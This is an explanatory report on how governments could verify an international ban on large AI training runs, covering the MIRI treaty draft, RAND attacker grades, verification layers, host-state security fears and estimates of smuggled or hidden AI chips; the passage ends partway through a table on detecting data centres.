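# Verifying an AI Training Ban Against State Adversaries: Threat Models and the Cost of Cheating

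## What would a ban on large AI training runs require governments to check?

A ban on large AI training runs would be a form of arms control, though no such treaty exists. Governments that joined would forbid everyone on their territory, including themselves, to train AI models with more than a fixed amount of computation. Advocates want a treaty because they fear that companies or states will build AI systems that nobody can control, and because neither the United States nor China, the two leading AI powers, is likely to stop while the other continues. Each would want proof that the other had stopped. Arms controllers call the search for that proof verification. The verifier is the state or international body that checks compliance, and the host state is the government being checked, on whose territory the chips are located.

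In November 2025, four members of the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, published a draft of such a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They offer the text as an illustration and describe many of its numbers as best guesses. The draft is still useful because it gives specific figures that anyone can use in calculations.

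### Training, inference and the chips that do both

An AI model of the current kind is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Training finds good values for the parameters by repeatedly running the model on huge amounts of data, comparing its output with a target, and adjusting them. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer requests, which leaves its parameters unchanged. A treaty that bans large training runs can therefore leave existing models in service, which is a large part of its political appeal. Allowing inference is also a large part of the difficulty, because the same chips do both jobs and a data centre looks much the same from the road whichever job it is doing.

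Training and inference are also hard to separate cleanly. Scher and colleagues count any process that optimises a model's parameters as training, including later adjustments to a finished model. One such process is reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the scores. Much of the work is generating the attempts, which would ordinarily be called inference.

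Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. A chip's speed is the number of FLOP it performs per second. The usual benchmark is Nvidia's H100 chip, which the draft rates at 990 trillion FLOP per second at a common level of numerical precision. An "H100-equivalent" is that much computing capacity, whoever made the chip.

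Speed multiplied by time gives the size of the run. Chips do not reach their rated speed in training, so this report assumes they reach half of it, as Scher and colleagues do in their cost estimates. One H100 would then need about 64 years to perform 10^24 operations (a one followed by 24 zeros), and a thousand would need about 23 days. Anyone who wants a large model within a useful time therefore needs chips by the thousand. These figures, and the similar ones below, are illustrative arithmetic, not measurements.

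This dependence gives a verifier something physical to look for. AI chips are specialised and expensive, and they come from a concentrated supply chain. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so a thousand would cost roughly $31 million before buildings and power. Most private individuals could not afford that, but a government with tens of billions to spend easily could. Against a state, the treaty therefore has to rely almost entirely on the difficulty of getting and running the chips unnoticed.

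### What the MIRI draft would forbid

The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must be approved and monitored, and may use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs are unrestricted.

A second limit, on hardware, requires any group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100-equivalents to be kept in a monitored facility. This supports the first limit because sixteen H100s at half speed would take about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP, too long for a forbidden run to be practical. But the same chips would pass 10^22 FLOP in about 15 days, so the hardware limit does much less to enforce the rules for the middle tier, where compliance would depend on people requesting the required approval.

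One obvious way to evade the ban is to own many small groups of chips and link them. Sixty-three groups of sixteen H100s add up to about a thousand. The draft's definition of a group is meant to prevent this. Chips count together if they share a location, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if someone has networked them to work on the same job. An inspector can look for the first two, but checking the third requires knowing what the chips are doing, which is what the verifier is trying to find out. Scher and colleagues treat the number 16 as a compromise, high enough to avoid affecting ordinary people and low enough to make training across scattered groups awkward.

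All of these numbers become less adequate as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for three years, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take about 3.7 × 10^22, and sixteen unmonitored H100s could train it in under two months. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into better training methods, a provision they expect to be controversial and say they are not excited about. Without it, they think any non-draconian verification scheme would last only a few years.

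The draft puts an Executive Council in charge, with the United States and China as its first members. A technical body under the Council has divisions for tracking chips, checking what they are used for, and controlling research. Intelligence and police agencies of the member states would find existing chips and bring them into monitored sites, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. The hope is that tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips would later make some of that intrusion unnecessary.

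Each council member can veto the technical body's decisions, so the United States and China, the two states with the most to hide, could block decisions by the organisation that inspects them. Scher and colleagues justify this arrangement as a reflection of where power lies. Their draft also supports separate American and Chinese efforts to check each other, including by satellite and signals intelligence, so that neither government has to trust the technical body alone. They reject a scheme in which states volunteer their chips, because Beijing and Washington would each assume the other was holding some back.

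### Two checks

Whatever the exact thresholds, the verifier has to check declared uses of computing power and search for undeclared ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mostly by researchers at the policy institute RAND, treats these as separate tasks.

The first check is whether the host state's reports are accurate. If a data centre's operator declares a month of inference on an existing model, for example, the verifier needs evidence that the chips did that work. One method is replay, in which the verifier reruns a random sample of the recorded computations on machines it trusts and compares the results. If the operator instead declares a medium-sized training run, the verifier has to confirm its size and methods.

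The second check is for undeclared work, first at known sites and then elsewhere, since accurate declarations can still be incomplete. Suppose a declared data centre has 10,000 H100-equivalents and its operator reports truthfully on 90% of the chips' time. The remaining 10% is equivalent to 1,000 chips running full time, enough for a run of 10^24 FLOP in about 23 days. Every declaration would pass replay because the prohibited run was never declared. To detect it, the verifier needs an independent estimate of the site's total work, for instance from its power use, to compare with the declared total.

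Governments would also have to look for undeclared sites and large collections of chips scattered over many places. Replay and power meters are useless here, because the verifier does not know where to put them. Scher and colleagues would combine chip supply chain records, mandatory reporting, intelligence work, monitoring of electricity consumption, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, which are visits to suspicious places. They also point out that a small share of the world's chips is still a great many chips, and that a forbidden run needs an absolute number of chips rather than a share. A verifier who accounts for 99 per cent of one million chips would still be missing 10,000.

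Governments would have to monitor declared data centres and search for secret ones. These two checks depend on each other, because if only one is strong, a cheat has a reason to train at the kind of site the weaker one covers.

Baker and colleagues are fairly optimistic that states could eventually do both. They base this on a literature review and 18 expert interviews. Their paper had not gone through formal peer review, and nobody has run the full system they describe. They also aim for a somewhat easier target than the MIRI draft does, which is to detect the use of thousands of AI chips for several months. Two thousand H100s running at half speed for two months would perform about 5 × 10^24 operations, five times the draft's limit. A training run just over that limit could therefore be smaller than any their methods are meant to catch.

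### Threat models

Whether a given check is good enough depends on who is trying to get past it. Security engineers write this down as a threat model, which for a training ban needs five parts:

- the actor, for example a company, a ministry or a faction within the army;
- the aim, such as one model above the limit or a lasting secret programme;
- the resources, in money, chips and skilled people;
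- the access, meaning what the actor can physically reach and alter;
- the tolerance of exposure, or how much the actor minds being found out, and how soon.

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification and list the drawbacks of each. The last column of the table, inferred from those drawbacks, shows the part of the threat model that each layer's value seems to depend on most.

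| Layer | Main drawback, per Baker and colleagues | Part that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside the chip | Severe security problems, including suppliers that the verifier cannot trust | Access |
| Devices that intercept data passing between chips | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chip | Access |
| Sensors (e.g. power meters) combined with replay | Unsolved technical problems; probably needs separate trusted computers | Resources, for faking plausible records |
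| Whistleblower programmes | Depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices | Actor |
| Interviews with staff | Depends on how well accomplices lie | Actor |
| National intelligence | Uncertain effect; hard for third parties to confirm | Resources, for concealment |

That column leaves out an actor's tolerance of exposure because that tolerance matters for every row. All six layers produce evidence, which deters only an actor that minds being exposed. Baker and colleagues mention that some mechanisms could also serve as enforcement tools, but they urge caution with those.

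One possible adversary is a government that has tens of billions of dollars, runs a declared data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents, and wants to train one model above the limit. It also wants to stay in the treaty, because it fears sanctions and fears that its rival would restart its own programme. A mix of sensors, replay and whistleblowers with a good chance of exposing the run within half a year would be very useful against this government, even though the run would be over by then, because the government wants to avoid being exposed at any date.

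A second government might differ from the first only in that its leadership has decided the finished model is worth whatever sanctions follow. Its 10,000 chips pass 10^24 FLOP in a little over two days, so the same sensors and whistleblowers, working as well as before, provide proof months too late. The measures that help against this government are those that slow the run, keep the chips out of its reach, or let other states act within days.

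Scher and colleagues concede the point in general terms. Their methods for finding covert violations do nothing to prevent open ones, so for those they rely on export controls and on enforcement ranging from sanctions to active disruption. They also acknowledge that leaving AI chips in existence may make the time to a breakout too short. Scrapping the chips and the factories might extend it to a decade or more, but would also end the useful inference that the treaty is meant to preserve. They would keep the chips and depend on strong verification backed by political will. Their limit of 10^24 FLOP is deliberately cautious, so crossing it would not in itself bring disaster. A run a hundred times larger would occupy the same 10,000 chips for about 234 days, which gives outsiders some time to respond if they learn of it early.

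### Where diplomacy stood at the end of 2026

No government has agreed to anything like this, but the United States and China have begun to talk about AI. On 24 September 2026, Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the two had just held their first AI dialogue. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington the same week. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a separate channel for communicating about incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, whereas the MIRI draft uses the word much more narrowly, to mean an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

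The AI incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to set up would let one government tell the other that something has gone wrong, but it gives neither the right to inspect the other's data centres. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek account of the summit, notes that the channel had no starting date and that neither the incidents nor the information to be exchanged had been defined. Trump's remarks also pointed away from verification. He told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and said of sharing with China, "I'm not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

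The two presidents met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for coordination against safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The next day, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a further understanding that no major military operation should start without a human involved. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" the same day. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), nobody gave details of their content, timing or application. A week later, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, found that neither side had explained how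 the military understanding would work.

None of these accounts mentions a limit on training, a duty to declare data centres or a right to inspect them, and neither of the two checks has begun. The military pledge concerns the use of finished models, so verifying it would not show what either country was training. Scher and colleagues foresee a staged path that starts with confidence-building and transparency, and an incident channel could count as an early step.

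On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy while it tried to build up its own production. The controls may limit China's computing power, but they also give it more reason to make chips at home, where an American verifier could not count them at the point of sale. The MIRI draft relies on a concentrated supply chain to track new chips.

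The other notable initiative is British. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, citing Politico, says Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes to unite rich countries around common AI standards in a "pact" during Britain's G20 presidency. Few people knew what form the pact would take, and it would need American and Chinese consent. Politico expected private talks aimed at an agreement a year later, but no substantive move when Britain took over the presidency in Miami.

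## Who might cheat, and with what resources?

Potential cheaters differ in how much they mind exposure, how much they can spend, and what they can get access to. A great power is the hardest case, and the reason is easier to see if we start with a company and then add the powers of a state.

### From a company to a great power

A large AI company that wants to train a model above the limit without its government noticing already has the chips and the money. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. The company can also do what it likes with its own machines, but it has no authority over the people who could expose it. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early proposal for monitoring training through the chips, points out that domestic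 regulators can demand records and impose civil and criminal penalties. Police can search the building, and an engineer who reports the run has the law on their side.

If an international verifier catches a company cheating, it still has to work out whether the host government knew. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud providers and governments to report violations. Either should notice a violation on its own premises or territory before an international body does, so failing to report one would suggest complicity. But a government could get around this rule by commissioning a banned training run from a company and then reporting that company once inspectors came close.

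A small state controls its own police, so it does not have to hide the project from them. It can make the project a state secret and order everyone involved to keep quiet. Money is unlikely to stop it either. At the price used earlier, 10,000 H100s would cost about $310 million, and RAND cites an allegation that North Korea, a poor country, spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations. Getting the chips is harder. Scher and Thiergart (2024) count fewer than 20 plants that fabricate cutting-edge AI chips in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an earlier MIRI report. A state without such a plant has to buy, smuggle or rent chips that another country made and could have counted.

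Another reason small states matter is that, as Baker and colleagues note, any state that hosts a lot of computing power could rent it to a party to the treaty. The treaty therefore needs the cooperation of countries with large data centres, even those that don't want to build advanced AI themselves.

A great power has everything the company and the small state have, and may also design and manufacture chips. Scher and Thiergart worry that such a state could plant a backdoor, a hidden way around the safeguards, during chip production. Once the chips are installed, the state controls the building, the power supply and the guards. Its intelligence service can vet the staff and watch the inspectors. An engineer who would have legal protection for reporting an employer may face a treason charge for reporting the state. Baker and colleagues expect a violator to confine the secret to a small group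 under surveillance.

Scher and Thiergart assume that a state would spend billions of dollars on its AI projects and perhaps billions more on defeating verification. They also warn against inferring what a state could do from what companies do now. Companies choose the cheapest method, but a state trying to avoid detection could accept a much less efficient one, such as spreading a training run across many small sites.

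Even a great power does not control its rivals' intelligence services, and it may still depend on foreign suppliers for the machines that make chips. It also needs people. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in the papers on three well-known models and found 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. Those lists probably leave out many others who would know something about the work, such as the staff who build and maintain the data centres. A secret project could be smaller than a commercial one, but every cut in staff is likely to make it slower or less skilled.

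### RAND's five grades of attacker

Designers need a shorthand for how capable an adversary they have in mind. Most of the recent literature uses a scale that RAND researchers drew up, in consultation with security experts, while studying how to prevent theft of the parameters of advanced models. The scale has five grades of "operational capacity", from OC1 to OC5. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the definitions unchanged.

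| Grade | People | Time | Budget | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hacker |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hacker trying easy targets |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Months | Up to $1 million | Criminal group or disgruntled employee |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions, with state support | A year | Up to $10 million | Routine work of a leading intelligence agency |
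| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Top priority of one of the most capable states |

The grades describe operations rather than organisations. A leading cyber power can run more than 100 operations a year at OC4, but only a handful at OC5. This limit gives some protection to a company that fears theft, since the company may not be anyone's top priority, but it gives little to a treaty verifier, because a government that has decided to break a major arms control treaty in secret would presumably treat the project as one of its most important.

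Published figures suggest that the United States and China could each afford the top grade, a billion-dollar operation spread over several years. RAND cites a budget of at least $3.7 billion for US military cyber operations in 2020, and a remark by the then FBI director implying that China has more than 175,000 hackers. A year of North Korea's alleged spending would not cover such an operation.

RAND has also defined five security levels, each meant to withstand the attacker grade with the same number. Most recent uses of the scale concern these defences. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extend the levels from models to the know-how behind them, and list 44 methods of attack on that know-how. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have begun to write a standard for the highest level, and claim only that such security "could plausibly thwart" the top operations.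 RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes purpose-built sites at the same level. All of this work concerns keeping attackers out of a facility whose owner wants to defend it.

A treaty verifier faces a different problem, because the facility's owner is the suspect. RAND acknowledges that most of its analysis of state attackers assumes a foreign country trying to steal a model unnoticed, and that defence is significantly harder where intelligence services operate against organisations on their own soil. Its list of attack methods includes armed break-ins and military takeovers, but a host state needs neither because it already has access to the facility. Classifying a host state as "OC5" therefore reflects its skill but understates its access. It may also understate its funding, since the OC5 budget stops at $1 billion, while Scher and Thiergart allow for several billion.

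The evidence is weakest for the top grade. RAND's experts agreed much more about what amateurs and criminals can do than about what states can do, and many national security experts told the researchers that most of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Published cases will therefore make states look less capable than they are. Price estimates can also understate what states can do. If a new way of breaking into a browser costs $500,000 to develop, a state that already has one can reuse it for very little.

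### What the published designs assume

Four influential works on verification all assume that the adversary is a capable state, but they describe it differently. The works are by Shavit, by Scher and Thiergart, by Baker and colleagues, and by Harack, Trager and colleagues, whose Oxford-led report, *Verification for International AI Governance*, was published in 2025.

| Work | Adversary | Access | Other important assumption |
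|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | A company or government, possibly helped by state hackers | Owns the chips and may attack hardware, software and supply chain | Cheats only if it can still appear compliant |
| Scher and Thiergart | A state at OC5 with billions to spend | Physical access to the chips | Leading powers strongly want an agreement |
| Baker and colleagues | A state determined to conceal a violation | May control the site and the chip supply chain | Picks whichever check is least likely to catch it |
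| Harack and colleagues | A state that also uses AI for military and intelligence work | Many sites, some of them secret for legitimate reasons | Training methods may improve quickly |

Shavit takes the term "covert adversary" from cryptography, where it means one that would gain from breaking the rule but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. This adversary may be extremely capable, but a high enough chance of detection will stop it. Scher and Thiergart also focus on covert violations and leave enforcement out of their scope. Neither design is meant to stop a government that decides to break the rules openly.

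Scher and Thiergart conclude from their threat model that verification and enforcement should increase the resources needed for a violation by several orders of magnitude, for example by making a forbidden run take over 100 times as long. They add that weaker measures can still be useful, especially in combination.

Harack and colleagues make four assumptions that they call pessimistic. The first is that developers will be able to train large models across many distant data centres with little loss of efficiency. The second is that algorithms may improve rapidly, so that a given amount of computing power produces much more capable models. The third is that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and the fourth is that future treaties may have to cover even those secret uses in detail. The first two assumptions mean that the verifier has to watch small sites as well as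 large ones. The other two mean that an honest government may have good reasons to keep inspectors out. A refusal is then much weaker evidence of cheating, because a government that was cheating would give the same reasons. None of the four assumptions is about the attacker's budget or skill.

Despite these assumptions, Harack and colleagues are optimistic. They think nobody could verify rules on data-centre computation if a treaty came into force today, but five years of serious effort would probably be enough. Scher and Thiergart are also hopeful, as are Baker and colleagues, provided that states invest in research and are willing to grant access. These opinions are not fully independent, because Scher co-wrote the Oxford report, and Miles Brundage co-wrote both that report and the paper by Baker and colleagues. The proposals still need testing by people who are trying to defeat them.

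### Adversaries with AI assistance

RAND's grades are based on staff and budget, and AI changes how much work a given staff and budget can do. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led the 2024 study that introduced the grades, expects AI models to make less-resourced adversaries increasingly capable. If he is right, a small state or criminal group could in time mount operations that once required a large intelligence agency, and a threat model based on today's staff numbers would be out of date within a few years.

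A great power already has plenty of skilled staff, so AI would help it cheat mainly by reducing the number of people who know the secret. Baker and colleagues warn that whistleblower programmes and interviews will become less effective as AI takes over engineering work, although people would still have to lead the project and build and maintain the data centre. If the ban covered only training, a state could lawfully run existing models in a declared data centre and use them to write the code for a forbidden training run elsewhere.

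Scher and Thiergart also raise the possibility that highly capable AI could help a state develop new ways of making chips, in which case watching today's small number of factories would no longer be enough. This is more speculative than the loss of whistleblowers, and the new production would presumably require a lot of physical construction that satellites or informants might notice.

One proposed remedy is to build AI systems that refuse to help violate international agreements. Scher and Thiergart think a few years of research could probably achieve this for current systems, but that it may be extremely difficult for much more capable ones. Baker and colleagues suggest going further and training AI systems that work as engineers to report violations. A state that controls its own models could train this behaviour out of them, but it would need people to do so, and any of them could reveal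 it. The verifier can also use AI, for instance to analyse data from chips and sensors, so it is unclear which side gains more overall.

### When the host state fears the inspectors

The host state has no reason to assume that the verifier is honest. Inspectors may work for a rival government, and they want access to some of the country's most valuable machines. They could steal a model's parameters or training methods. Monitoring devices could contain hidden functions for espionage or sabotage. Even a list of data centres could serve as a list of targets in a war, although Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union still told each other where their nuclear bases were.

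The openness that would prove a state's compliance may also make that state less secure. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff and regard it as the central political obstacle to some agreements. A design therefore has to withstand both a host state that wants to fool the devices and a verifier that wants to misuse them.

Baker and colleagues suggest several precautions for the devices. All parties would use the same design, keep it as simple as possible and publish it. The host state would oversee manufacturing, scan the finished devices and take a random sample apart. It would also limit what the devices can transmit, often by keeping them off the internet. The verifier would want a supply chain it trusts and enclosures that reveal tampering. A shared design also gives both governments a reason to report weaknesses, because any flaw would affect the devices used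 to monitor their rival as well as those at home.

Some of these precautions work against each other. A device with no internet connection cannot easily leak secrets or receive a command to sabotage a data centre, but it also cannot raise an alarm immediately. If inspectors collect its records every month, a two-day training run can end weeks before they read them. Publishing the design helps the host state's engineers look for ways to defeat it, but it also helps independent experts find the same weaknesses first. One expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed described a hardware security laboratory that does about 90 per cent of its testing on open designs for this reason.

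The host state will be most worried about devices that can switch its chips off. Under some proposals, chips slow down or stop unless they regularly receive a new licence. A verifier that issued the licences could shut down a rival's AI industry in a crisis. Baker and colleagues describe a milder arrangement in which a small, known set of the host state's own chips grants the licences while the verifier monitors all communication with them. The verifier would learn about every licence but could not refuse one, and the host state would keep spare licensing chips in secure places in case of sabotage. This scheme is easier for the host state to accept, but it gives the verifier only information, which does not help against a government that does not mind exposure.

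A different method protects the host state's data while the verifier checks it. Harack and colleagues would have the parties build a neutral data centre that both can inspect and neither can use alone. The process has four steps:

- When a chip does some work, hardware that both sides trust produces a short string computed from the data and code involved. The string, called a cryptographic commitment, reveals nothing about them.
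- The verifier receives the string and keeps it.
- Later, the host state brings the actual data to the neutral data centre. Recomputing the string shows whether these are the same data.
- Agreed programs test whether the work broke the rules, and only the result leaves the building.

The verifier can also keep its test questions secret so the host state cannot prepare for them. Baker and colleagues describe a similar facility in which the verifier supplies and secures the computers, while the host state controls the space around them, supervises the operators and checks what they take out. If the output is only "pass" or "fail", it leaves very little room for smuggling out a model.

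This would greatly ease the fear of theft, provided that both governments trust the hardware, which would be hard to achieve. Harack and colleagues say that nobody can check the entire structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it, so they favour simpler devices made with older technology for much of the monitoring. They also recommend keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military equipment, which would limit the damage a spy could do and give a host state fewer good excuses for turning inspectors away.

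### Would a government that signed the treaty want to cheat?

A sceptic could argue that these measures are designed for an adversary that will never exist, because governments would agree to such intrusive rules only if advanced AI frightened them, and a frightened government would not build it in secret. This objection seems to apply to Scher and Thiergart, who assume both that political will is comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, but on a global scale, and that states will spend billions on evading the resulting agreement.

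One argument for expecting governments to cheat is that the benefits of a more capable model go mainly to whoever develops it, while everyone shares the risk of catastrophe. Whether this gives a government reason to cheat depends on how likely it thinks a catastrophe is. Suppose a government values a secret lead at 10 units and believes a forbidden run has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster in which each of ten countries, including its own, would lose 100 units. Its own expected loss is 5 units, so it gains by cheating, even though the expected loss to all ten countries together is 50. If it puts the chance of disaster at 20 per cent, its own expected loss rises to 20 units and it has no reason to cheat, even if no one is watching.

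The sceptic is right about governments that are frightened enough, and Scher and Thiergart also limit their argument to cases in which governments see the risk as fairly low. But a government deciding whether to cheat will consider the risk of its own secret training run, which it may think is much lower than the risk of AI generally. Its scientists may say they know how to do the work safely. A new leader may take the danger less seriously than the one who signed, and some governments may have signed mainly to slow down a rival.

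A government may also start a secret programme because it believes its rival is cheating, even if it would have preferred that neither side had one. Baker and colleagues point out that restraint by one side can leave it at a disadvantage while doing little to reduce the danger, because the other side's systems may cause the same harm.

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which had no inspection system, and then ran a large secret weapons programme. By contrast, as Shavit notes, Russia let American inspectors make random checks of its missiles under the START treaties in return for certainty that the United States was keeping to the same limits. These cases are weak evidence about AI, because neither involved a technology that the signatories believed might escape their control. They do suggest that a state's signature alone is little assurance that it will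 comply.

Even if every signatory were honest, each would still need verification to reassure it about the others. An intelligence agency can estimate how many chips a rival has and how skilled its engineers are, but it cannot be sure what the rival's leaders intend, now or in five years. So it will probably judge the treaty by what the rival could do without being caught. I think this is the better reason to design verification against a capable state, because it does not depend on predicting that states will cheat.

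### The cost of waiting for a worst-case design

A more practical objection is that insisting on a system that can withstand a great power may delay any agreement until it is too late. Scher and Thiergart say that the vast majority of the mechanisms they discuss need years of research first, and the Oxford estimate for data-centre rules is about five years. If training methods kept becoming three times as efficient each year, as in the trend mentioned earlier, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take about 4 × 10^21 after five years, which is below the level at which the MIRI draft requires any approval.

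Delay can therefore do as much damage as a weak inspection system, but starting early also has drawbacks. Scher and Thiergart argue that greater access can often substitute for missing technology, and that physical inspections could begin immediately. In practice, a great power would have to let foreign inspectors, and perhaps permanent cameras, into its data centres before the devices meant to protect its secrets were ready. Whistleblower programmes and interviews would be less intrusive and could also start soon, but they are the easiest measures for a state to defeat if it can compel silence.

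A lower standard might be good enough for a first agreement, particularly one aimed at companies or smaller states. Scher and Thiergart list less capable adversaries and domestic regulation as a priority for future work. Standards could also reasonably differ between parts of the system. Governments can add inspectors or visit more often within months of finding a weakness, but they generally cannot fix a hardware flaw in a chip after it leaves the factory. Chips and other devices that will stay in use for years therefore need to meet the worst-case standard from the start.

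## How much computing power could a state keep hidden?

The hidden share, f, is the fraction of computing power that the verifier neither knows about nor monitors. The verifier has to estimate f indirectly, because any chip an inspector has counted is no longer hidden. It must estimate how many chips exist, subtract the ones it has found, and judge how much of the difference is due to concealment and how much to poor record-keeping.

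A verifier can estimate a state's hidden computing power by subtracting the chips inspectors have found from the chips manufacturers have made, but small errors in these counts can greatly change the result. Suppose manufacturers have made 20 million H100-equivalents and inspectors have found 19.9 million. Then 100,000, or 0.5%, appear to be hidden. But if the production figure could be wrong by 2% in either direction, the number missing could be anything from zero to 500,000. A verifier would therefore also look for the buildings, electricity use and people that a secret project needs.

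### Counting chips from the factory

New chips are the easiest to count. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, that three firms make the fast memory those processors need, and that only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could follow each chip from these few companies to a monitored site. However, the paper does not cover how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement at home. A host state with its own chip factories could also falsify their production records.

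Chips sold before the treaty are harder to trace. Scher and colleagues would start with several years of sales records from manufacturers and distributors. They think even classified government programmes probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, has tried to identify who owns the world's AI chips from public information. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to specific companies. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million were in China and 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving about a million chips, or 5% of the total, untraced. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

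A verifier can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI had identified facilities holding only 15% of the chips, although it was looking only for large sites. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, puts about 99% of AI computing power in large data centres that states could declare. Both figures can be right, since an owner can declare a site that outsiders have never found. The gap suggests that a verifier would depend heavily on honest declarations.

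Even the world total is uncertain. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had overstated its total by around a million H100-equivalents, or 5%, because it had not subtracted Oracle's chips properly. That error was as large as the unexplained remainder in Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate. A treaty body could demand company accounts and should be more accurate, but it would have to reduce an error of that size about fiftyfold to measure a hidden share of 0.1%.

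Baker and colleagues suggest cross-checking with suppliers of other specialised data-centre equipment. A state that had removed 10,000 chips from the records would then also have to explain or conceal its purchases of cooling and networking equipment.

### Chips that escape export controls

Chip smuggling into China is probably the best available evidence of how many chips can get past a government trying to control them. The United States bans the sale of its most capable AI chips to Chinese buyers, who have bought them anyway.

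*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a working paper by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024. Six news outlets had independently reported large-scale smuggling, including a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s. That is $50,000 per chip, compared with the price of about $31,000 used earlier. The two prices may not cover the same equipment, but a premium of that size would not stop a state.

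Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Listings with a stated quantity averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for separate cards. Together the listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable, since sellers can exaggerate and several may advertise the same goods.

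Later estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled through the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The low end roughly matches the nearly 300,000 documented in indictments and investigative reporting. The median would be about a third of China's total computing power. It also exceeds China's legal purchases from foreign suppliers, which ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts at just over 460,000 H100-equivalents.

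Trade statistics provide a partial check on chip smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At $50,000 per chip, the $3.2 billion gap would be about 64,000 chips on this one route.

Epoch AI's range is 1.5% to 8% of a world total of 20 million. That range would be the wrong figure for the hidden share under a treaty, because an export control gives nobody the right to inspect Chinese data centres. The owner of a smuggled chip can install it in an ordinary commercial facility, where treaty inspectors might find it on their first visit.

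But most of the known smugglers were traders seeking profit. A government planning to cheat could use its intelligence services and start before the treaty came into force. It could also buy chips that traders had already smuggled in, which have no sales record leading to their present owner. The smuggling figures are therefore better evidence of how weak sales records are than of what a full inspection system would miss.

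### Looking for buildings

A large data centre is difficult to disguise because it uses a great deal of electricity and has to get rid of the resulting heat. Koopmanschap and Barten work out how the visible signs fade as a site gets smaller.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | How unusual it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very unusual on a building of only 2,000 square metres |
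| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Similar to a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | About 0.1 megawatts | Small outdoor condensers | Fits in a 12-metre container |

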